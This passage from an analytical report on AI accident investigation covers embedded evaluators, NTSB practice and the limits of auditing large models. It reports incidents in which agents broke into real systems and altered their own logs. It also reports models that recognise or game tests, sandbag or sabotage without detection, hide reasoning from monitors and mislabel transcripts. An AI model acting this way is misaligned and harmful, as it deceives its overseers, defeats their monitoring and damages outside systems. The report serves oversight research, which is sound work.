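METR's position is the highest of three levels that Anthropic is creating:

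| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Information for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can challenge this publicly |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is at the first level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

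Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the design of its models because the evaluators may also work for other companies, though it may share details when the stakes justify it. The METR team also keeps its work from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic but makes it harder for METR to notice the same fault in two companies' models.

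Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank cannot choose its regulator or negotiate the examiners' right to be there. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners, while six people at an AI company would struggle to read all the internal reports and also design their own tests. The number of people probably matters less for diagnosing one incident than for watching a whole company, since three investigators learned a great deal about the Hugging Face attack, though AI models did most of their reading.

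Climate process teams also put outside liaisons in modelling centres, but the liaisons were there to improve a model and had no duty to tell the public about its faults.

### Who pays the evaluators?

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was a business partner, the consulting firm Accenture, which it appointed on 18 September. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists the tasks as evaluating models, trying to make them misbehave, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were still no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

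Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work but says that governments or a pooled fund should pay in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day Accenture was appointed, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. They wanted AI companies not to own or control an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and they opposed any payment that depends on the findings.

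Accenture does not meet the condition about other business. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 of Accenture's staff to use Claude, so a critical report could harm a product that Accenture helps to sell. This does not show that Faculty's staff would soften a finding, and Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI may help it notice faults that arise in deployment. But readers would have more reason to trust its reports if a public fund paid for the work and Accenture published enough evidence for others to check them.

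Critics, including former White House adviser David Sacks, have also questioned METR's independence, pointing to its ties with Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Donations fund it, and in August it reported commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. It does accept free use of companies' models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, and it needs the companies' permission to do much of its work.

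### What companies redact in practice

Two of METR's reviews of Anthropic show that a company's formal right to redact does not predict how much it will remove. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic redact any part of it or veto it entirely, but Anthropic removed nothing. METR made small changes after Anthropic commented and says none of them altered its conclusions.

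METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed sixteen days later and examined how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. This time METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

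The difference is probably due to how much METR had seen, since an evaluator with deeper access learns more that the company wants to keep secret. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal risk report. For the November assessment, METR spent about 11 weeks with internal data, including benchmark scores of unreleased models, and interviewed employees.

The redactions also affected some kinds of finding more than others. METR could publish its estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but it could say much less about why. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing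 exactly what drove the speed-up would be commercially harmful and might help other companies go faster.

The same conflict could arise when an outsider diagnoses a fault. A company can usually describe a symptom without revealing much, but the cause may be a reward or training method it considers a trade secret. An outside report could then include a cause that readers cannot check.

A heavily redacted report can still contradict the company. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. It also said the public version of the risk report understated how much research was speeding up.

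### How US accident investigators work

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that Congress created to investigate transport accidents, as the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *National Transportation Safety Board Reauthorization* (2022) explains. It can investigate without being invited. By law, its investigators can enter an accident site, examine wreckage and records, and issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over evidence. After a major accident, the board sends a "go team" of specialists, who lead groups working on subjects such as the engines or the weather.

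The board has too few specialists to know every aircraft in detail, so it admits manufacturers, airlines and other organisations as *parties*, which lend technical staff to these groups. They may not send lawyers or people who represent insurers or claimants. Parties help establish the facts and may submit their own conclusions, but the board's staff write the analysis and its members vote on the probable cause.

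The board investigates to prevent another accident, while the courts and other authorities decide who should pay or be punished. The law bars lawyers from using the board's report as evidence in a civil suit for damages, although they can still use much of the underlying factual evidence. This gives companies and their employees less reason to hide mistakes from investigators.

The board can examine a company's trade secrets, and it can publish them when this is necessary to protect health and safety. The company normally has a chance to comment first, but the board makes the final decision, whereas in the AI arrangements so far the developer has made it.

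The investigation of a January 2025 collision between an army helicopter and American Airlines Flight 5342 included a kind of counterfactual test. Investigators simulated the flight with an alerting system that the airliner did not have. In the simulation, the crew would have received a first warning 59 seconds before the collision and a second at 35 seconds, according to the NTSB. The test does not show whether they would have avoided the helicopter. The final report contained 74 findings and 50 recommendations, according to the *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026).

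The NTSB cannot force anyone to follow its recommendations. It told a Senate committee that, in 2023, nearly 300 of its aviation recommendations had not yet been carried out. After the 2025 collision, it objected that a House bill did not fully implement its recommendations, and then advised the members of Congress who were revising the bill.

A more serious weakness of the party system is that a manufacturer may help investigate its own mistake. Boeing was a party to the investigation of TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747 that exploded in 1996. The company told investigators it had no studies of whether vapour in the centre fuel tank could ignite, but it had withheld one on the tanks of military aircraft. The board then asked the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, to review its methods. RAND concluded in 2000 that parties supply knowledge the board could not get elsewhere, but that their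 conflicts of interest can threaten an investigation. It recommended using more independent specialists from universities and government laboratories.

### Would a similar board work for AI?

An AI accident board could open an inquiry without the developer's consent and demand complete records. After the Hugging Face attack, it could have required OpenAI to keep the research model available for tests. It could also question other organisations, such as the outside partner that built all the tests in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems. An inquiry that depends on Anthropic's cooperation might never obtain that partner's records.

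Failures of AI models may also cross borders. When an American-made aircraft crashes abroad, an international convention lets US investigators take part in the other country's inquiry, as the NTSB did after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. An AI board would need similar agreements if, for example, a model developed in California caused harm in Europe.

One argument against such a board is that its staff would see the training methods of several competitors, and a leak could help a rival or someone who wanted to attack a model. METR's two security incidents suggest that attackers are already interested in organisations that hold such information. The NTSB's rules show that a public body can examine trade secrets without routinely publishing them, but the design of an aircraft part is usually harder to copy than a training method that fits in a few lines of text.

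Expertise is also scarce. A government agency would have to compete for researchers with AI companies that pay far more, and it would probably borrow staff from developers as parties to the investigation, creating the same conflict of interest as in aviation. The methods are also much less mature than in aviation, where aircraft carry standard flight recorders and engineers know how metal fails under stress. Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. She therefore thinks it is premature to talk of "auditing" this risk, and wants the evidence made public so that researchers can develop standards. A board that issued official findings too early could give a weak method undeserved authority.

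Disclosure may be the hardest problem. Often only the developer knows that one of its agents broke out of a test, whereas an airliner crash is impossible to hide. Anthropic found its fourth incident in its own records, which it could have left unsearched. If every disclosure led to a compulsory public inquiry, a company might search less thoroughly or describe an incident as minor. Aviation partly solves this problem for mistakes that cause no accident. Pilots can report them confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for unintentional violations that they report. An AI board could similarly protect companies and employees that report early, and penalize those that conceal a serious incident.

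These objections count against sending every failure to a public board. They are weaker for the few incidents that harm outsiders, where the victims may already know that something happened and have no contract entitling them to the developer's records. For ordinary faults, the developer can usually investigate faster, and embedded evaluators can check how thoroughly it searched. A board would be most useful when the developer and the people it harmed disagree, or when the developer refuses to let outsiders see the evidence.

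### What the accord and current laws require

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. They pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but the accord is voluntary. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies still largely control what outsiders can see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public.

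The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. It also lets the European Commission evaluate these models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to them, including their source code. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Its powers are closer to the NTSB's than anything in the voluntary agreements. But the Commission has to enforce the law as well as understand what went wrong, so developers have more reason to be guarded.

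An accompanying EU code of practice calls for independent outside evaluations, with exceptions, and for a root-cause analysis in reports of serious incidents. Developers can choose whether to sign it.

California's law on frontier AI, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and how they use outside evaluators, but does not require them to hire any. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model counts as such an incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would not qualify on that ground. A model deceiving its developer to get around its controls can also count, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows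 a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

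## What limits the auditing of very large models?

A law can give investigators a developer's records, but even the developer struggles to answer some questions with them. After the 2026 break-ins, Anthropic could search its own models, transcripts and training data, but it found no single root cause. More money or wider access would reduce some obstacles, but others require methods that nobody has yet.

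### The cost of repeating a training run

Scientists at NCAR ran their climate model nearly 300 times to find out why it was too warm. Nobody can train a very large language model that many times. AI companies seldom publish what a full run costs, but the time alone would be prohibitive. If a run takes three months, 300 in a row would take 75 years, and running them all at once would take 300 times as many chips. Even the 11 runs needed to test ten changes one at a time would take almost three years.

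Experiments on small models take far less computing than experiments on large ones. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) describes 1,601 training methods, each limited to about half an hour on one AI chip. Eight chips could run all of them in about four days. But a remedy that works in a small model may fail in a large one.

Anthropic tried a compromise with Claude Mythos 5, the model behind its most worrying break-in. It took a checkpoint from midway through reinforcement learning and continued the training with more tasks that teach a model to respect limits. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10, the average score for biased reasoning was about 5.2 at the checkpoint, 2.8 after the extra tasks and 4.1 in the finished Mythos 5. This is fairly good evidence that the extra tasks help, but the experiment cannot show where the biased reasoning came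 from, because the model already had it at the checkpoint.

Anthropic had also trained two versions of Mythos 5 before its release. The first included a few early tasks of this kind, such as impossible assignments where the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. The second left them out, and its training also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation. Anthropic released it because employees found it much more usable. The company now thinks that leaving out the tasks was a mistake and probably made the model less aligned. But because the versions differed in two ways, comparing them cannot show how much the missing tasks mattered.

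With more money, a company could start new training runs from more checkpoints and narrow down when a fault appeared, but it could not afford to test every combination of changes. Outsiders would need access to the checkpoints and the training code to run any of these tests.

### Rare failures

A model that passes every test may still fail often enough to matter. Suppose it fails with probability p in each run. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

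(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

After 1,300 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/1,300, or about 0.23%. If people then use the model ten million times, the test result is compatible with up to about 23,000 failures. This is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures this allows in ten million runs |
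|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,300 | 0.23% | 23,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but often they are not. Anthropic's test of biased reasoning used 12 scenarios, each run five times. Sixty independent runs without a failure would give a bound of about 5%. If the five repeats of each scenario always gave the same result, the 60 runs would count as only 12, and the bound would be about 22%.

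The bound also assumes that the grader detects every failure. If the grader detects only half of them, the bound doubles, so 1,300 runs with no detected failures would be consistent with up to 46,000 failures in ten million runs.

The hardest assumption to meet is that the tests resemble real use. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that seen in the break-ins. The company had never tried a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and that could not be solved within the permitted systems. Running the existing tests ten times as often would not have covered this situation. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that no finite set of tests can establish the failure rate of a general-purpose model, because people can give it an effectively unlimited range of inputs.

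Navaie's own pilot study shows how little a small sample can rule out. He checked ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent check of its main claim. The 95% interval still allowed a true share of up to 27.8%. (He used a different formula from the one above.)

More money helps auditors with rare failures by paying for more test runs. Ten times as many runs without a failure cut the upper bound on the failure rate to a tenth. Access to records of real work also helps, because it provides many realistic cases. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model released in September, describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks. Astra's result was not perfect, and even a perfect result on that many tasks would be consistent with about 560 failures in ten million.

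### Incidents that may not happen again

Agents act on services that other people run, and those services respond. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into a company's database. The repository removed the package within an hour. Investigators cannot repeat the incident on the real internet without attacking someone, so they have to use a simulation.

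A single transcript can also mislead auditors, because a model's behaviour varies by chance from run to run. An internal research model involved in another of the break-ins stopped its attack after identifying its target as real. When Anthropic restarted the model from that point many times, it stopped in only about 5.5% of the restarts, so the original transcript alone would have made the model look far more cautious than it was.

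When agents influence one another, restarting a single agent may not recreate the incident. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack in which an agent could find notes on a message board, but it left out the hundreds of other agents. None of the eight released Claude models it tested attacked the simulated Hugging Face, while a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in scoring attacked it in 38% of runs. This suggests that rewarding a model for cheating raises the risk of such an attack. It does not show that the released models would have stayed out of the real attack, which other agents had already joined.

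Developers can ease this problem with few resources by saving what they need to rerun an agent, though these records cannot cover requests that the agent did not send in the original run. Recreating a large group of agents would take far more resources.

### Models that recognise tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Apollo Research found signs of it in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast.

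Such figures usually rely on what the model writes, so they may miss test awareness that the model does not mention. *When Your Model Games Its Own Tests* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Apollo saw less test awareness in the reasoning of GPT-5.6 than in that of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have learned not to mention them. METR raised a similar concern that future models might appear to improve because they had learned to avoid detection.

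In a hypothetical example, a model misbehaves in 5% of runs when it does not recognise a test and never when it does. If it recognises 41% of the tests, the measured rate is 0.59 × 5%, or about 3%, which understates the problem, but not by much. If it recognises 95% of the tests without saying so, the measured rate falls to 0.25%, and the examiners cannot tell from the score that it understates the problem.

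OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines *metagaming* as a model's reasoning about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. Metagaming becomes *oversight gaming* when the model acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result is supposed to mean. Such cheating can make a result almost useless. Vaughan cites a METR estimate that a model could complete tasks 11.3 hours long if METR counted cheating as failure, but more than 270 hours long if it counted cheating as success.

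Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites a study by Lindner and colleagues in which Gemini models recognised that a test was meant to detect a particular bad action and then deliberately took it. Another study found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often treated its surroundings as a puzzle or a simulation without consequences.

Anthropic ran into the same difficulty when it recreated the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In every harmful run, the model correctly believed that at least part of the situation was fake, so these rates may overstate how often the models would do severe harm if they thought the systems were real. The rates are still worrying because Mythos 5 had also called the real internet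 a simulation.

Funding for more realistic tests would help, as would access to the material that models handle in ordinary work. A company can also monitor its models in real use, where there is no test to recognise. But examiners have no dependable way to measure a model's awareness of being tested when its output doesn't reveal it, so they cannot say how far to correct the model's score.

### Reasoning that people cannot read

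Investigators get many of their ideas from a model's chain of thought, which may become less informative. According to OpenAI, Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. Forkast puts the increase in control at 16.1% to 60.9%. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage that internal monitors missed. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text.

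OpenAI says Astra is better aligned than Sol overall, with roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour on the programming tasks. If the system that raised these flags relied on the chain of thought, some of the drop could be because Astra's reasoning reveals less. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

The design of a model can also move reasoning out of the text. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a *looped* design, in which a model passes its internal numbers through the same layers several times, so it can do more of its work without writing anything down. Experts Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the design further, until people could not read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard.

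The warning-shot post makes a good case that investigators would need readable reasoning even if a monitor could answer every yes-or-no question about a model perfectly, because they would still have to know which questions to ask. When Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results, for example, few people would have thought to ask whether it believed it was under attack. The post credits this argument mostly to Rohin Shah and offers it in reply to people who think readable reasoning is unnecessary as long as a monitor can still answer questions about what the model is doing.

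Readable reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic gave the transcripts of its break-ins to a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8. With the chain of thought included, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's claims that everything was simulated. Without the chain of thought, it flagged about 50%. But the reasoning helped with the internal research model, which the monitor caught only because the model had written about the harm it was causing. The monitor found nothing suspicious in that model's actions alone. It would be sensible to run the monitor on each transcript both with and without the reasoning.

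Even with more access, auditors cannot recover reasoning that a model never wrote. Developers could choose designs that keep a model's reasoning readable, but this might reduce performance, and a company has little reason to do it alone. The alternative is a better method for reading a model's internals, but the tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested did not help agents predict which prompt changes would alter a model's behaviour.

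### Records that a model can change

If an agent can edit the record of its own actions, investigators see only what it has left there. Agents had altered about 7% of the transcripts in the Hugging Face inquiry. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence in its own four incidents, but that finding was only as reliable as the logs. In October 2026, METR argued that tools for observing AI models should count as security-critical, since models have begun to cover up misbehaviour.

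A separate system should write the log, the agent should have no access to it, and nobody should be able to change an entry afterwards. Keeping a copy with an outside organisation would also reveal any changes the company made later. Tampering with logs may be the easiest limit on auditing to reduce, because security engineers already protect financial and medical records in similar ways. However, a secure log can still contain false statements. It would have preserved Mythos 5's mistaken claims about a simulation as accurately as its actions.

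### More evidence than people can read

Anthropic's search for further break-ins left 9.2 million transcripts that needed a closer look. One person spending five minutes on each would need about 380 working years to read them all. Some would take far longer, because the runs in the known incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours. Models therefore have to do most of the reading, but the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack found their own AI analysts unreliable.

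A model that checks another model may share its blind spots. If two reviewers each miss 10% of serious incidents independently, both will miss only 1%, but a second reviewer that misses the same incidents as the first adds nothing. This overlap is more likely between two copies of one model or two models from one developer. A reviewing model may also have its own aims. In simulations by Anthropic, AI agents mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later.

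Investigators can reduce the effect of grading errors by comparing results instead of relying on a single rate. Anthropic could not check all its automatic graders' decisions by hand, so it places most trust in differences between versions of the same experiment. If a grader misses half of the failures in every version, true failure rates of 40% and 20% appear as 20% and 10%, and the first is still twice the second. The comparison becomes unreliable if the grader makes more errors on one version than on the other.

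The case for automation is that it already does some alignment research well. In the August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten known failures, including deception, flattery and leaking private information, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, proposing and testing training methods and reading one another's results. They never saw the test questions, and a separate benchmark they did not know about tested whether improvements generalized.

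The agents reduced all ten failures. The top method for each also did better than the untreated model on the hidden benchmark, and the gains held in models up to 4.7 times larger. The study measures progress as the share of the possible improvement:

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A rise from 0.40 to 0.91, for instance, closes 85% of the gap. Anthropic reports that the agents closed that share of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. The 28 researchers submitted 30 ideas on seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

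The fixes may also have weakened the model's general abilities. Each method had to pass a check of these abilities, but scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These drops were within the margin of error. The check could not detect a fall of less than about 11 to 13 points, so it could rule out a collapse but not a moderate loss.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the study's reported methods came from a cheating attempt. Opus 4.8 both powered the agents and confirmed the cheating, so the true number could be higher if it tends to miss its own cheating.

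The study's main weakness for diagnosis is that an agent can reduce a symptom without learning its cause. The agent also needs a benchmark that measures the failure. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before the break-ins, so automated researchers would have had no score to improve. More computing would let them repair known faults faster, but it would not necessarily help them find unknown ones.

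### Can a weaker investigator diagnose a stronger model?

People will eventually have to investigate models that are more capable than any investigator they trust. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) places this problem within *scalable oversight*, the field that studies how to align models smarter than people.

The warning-shot post is fairly optimistic about the near future. It argues that a weaker investigator can learn a great deal about a stronger agent by putting it in many slightly different situations and watching what changes. The investigator chooses the situations and can restart the agent from the same moment hundreds of times, and the agent does not remember the earlier attempts. The investigator has to notice when the agent behaves differently, for instance when nobody seems to be watching, but does not need to be able to do the agent's work.

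Experiments provide some evidence that weaker models can be useful. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that AI agents had outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full training. However, the two models scored 156 and 158 on a general capability index, and the stronger one was not trying to resist, so the result is only weak evidence of what would happen with a large capability gap or an uncooperative model.

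According to the post itself, a capable misaligned model would probably act where it had an innocent excuse, which would make its motive harder to prove. It could also behave well in all the altered situations if it recognised them as tests. Anthropic adds that future models' actions may become too sophisticated for a test to simulate realistically.

Auditing very large models depends largely on finding evidence that the model does not control. The monitor that Mythos 5's reasoning had persuaded did much better when it looked only at the actions. But this worked because the actions were recognisably harmful, and a much more capable model might do harm in ways that a weaker investigator would not recognise. The post acknowledges such a limit, predicting that model forensics will work on powerful AI systems but not on a superintelligence. It suggests that forensics will matter most before a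 superintelligence exists, when proof that a model is scheming could still persuade people to act.
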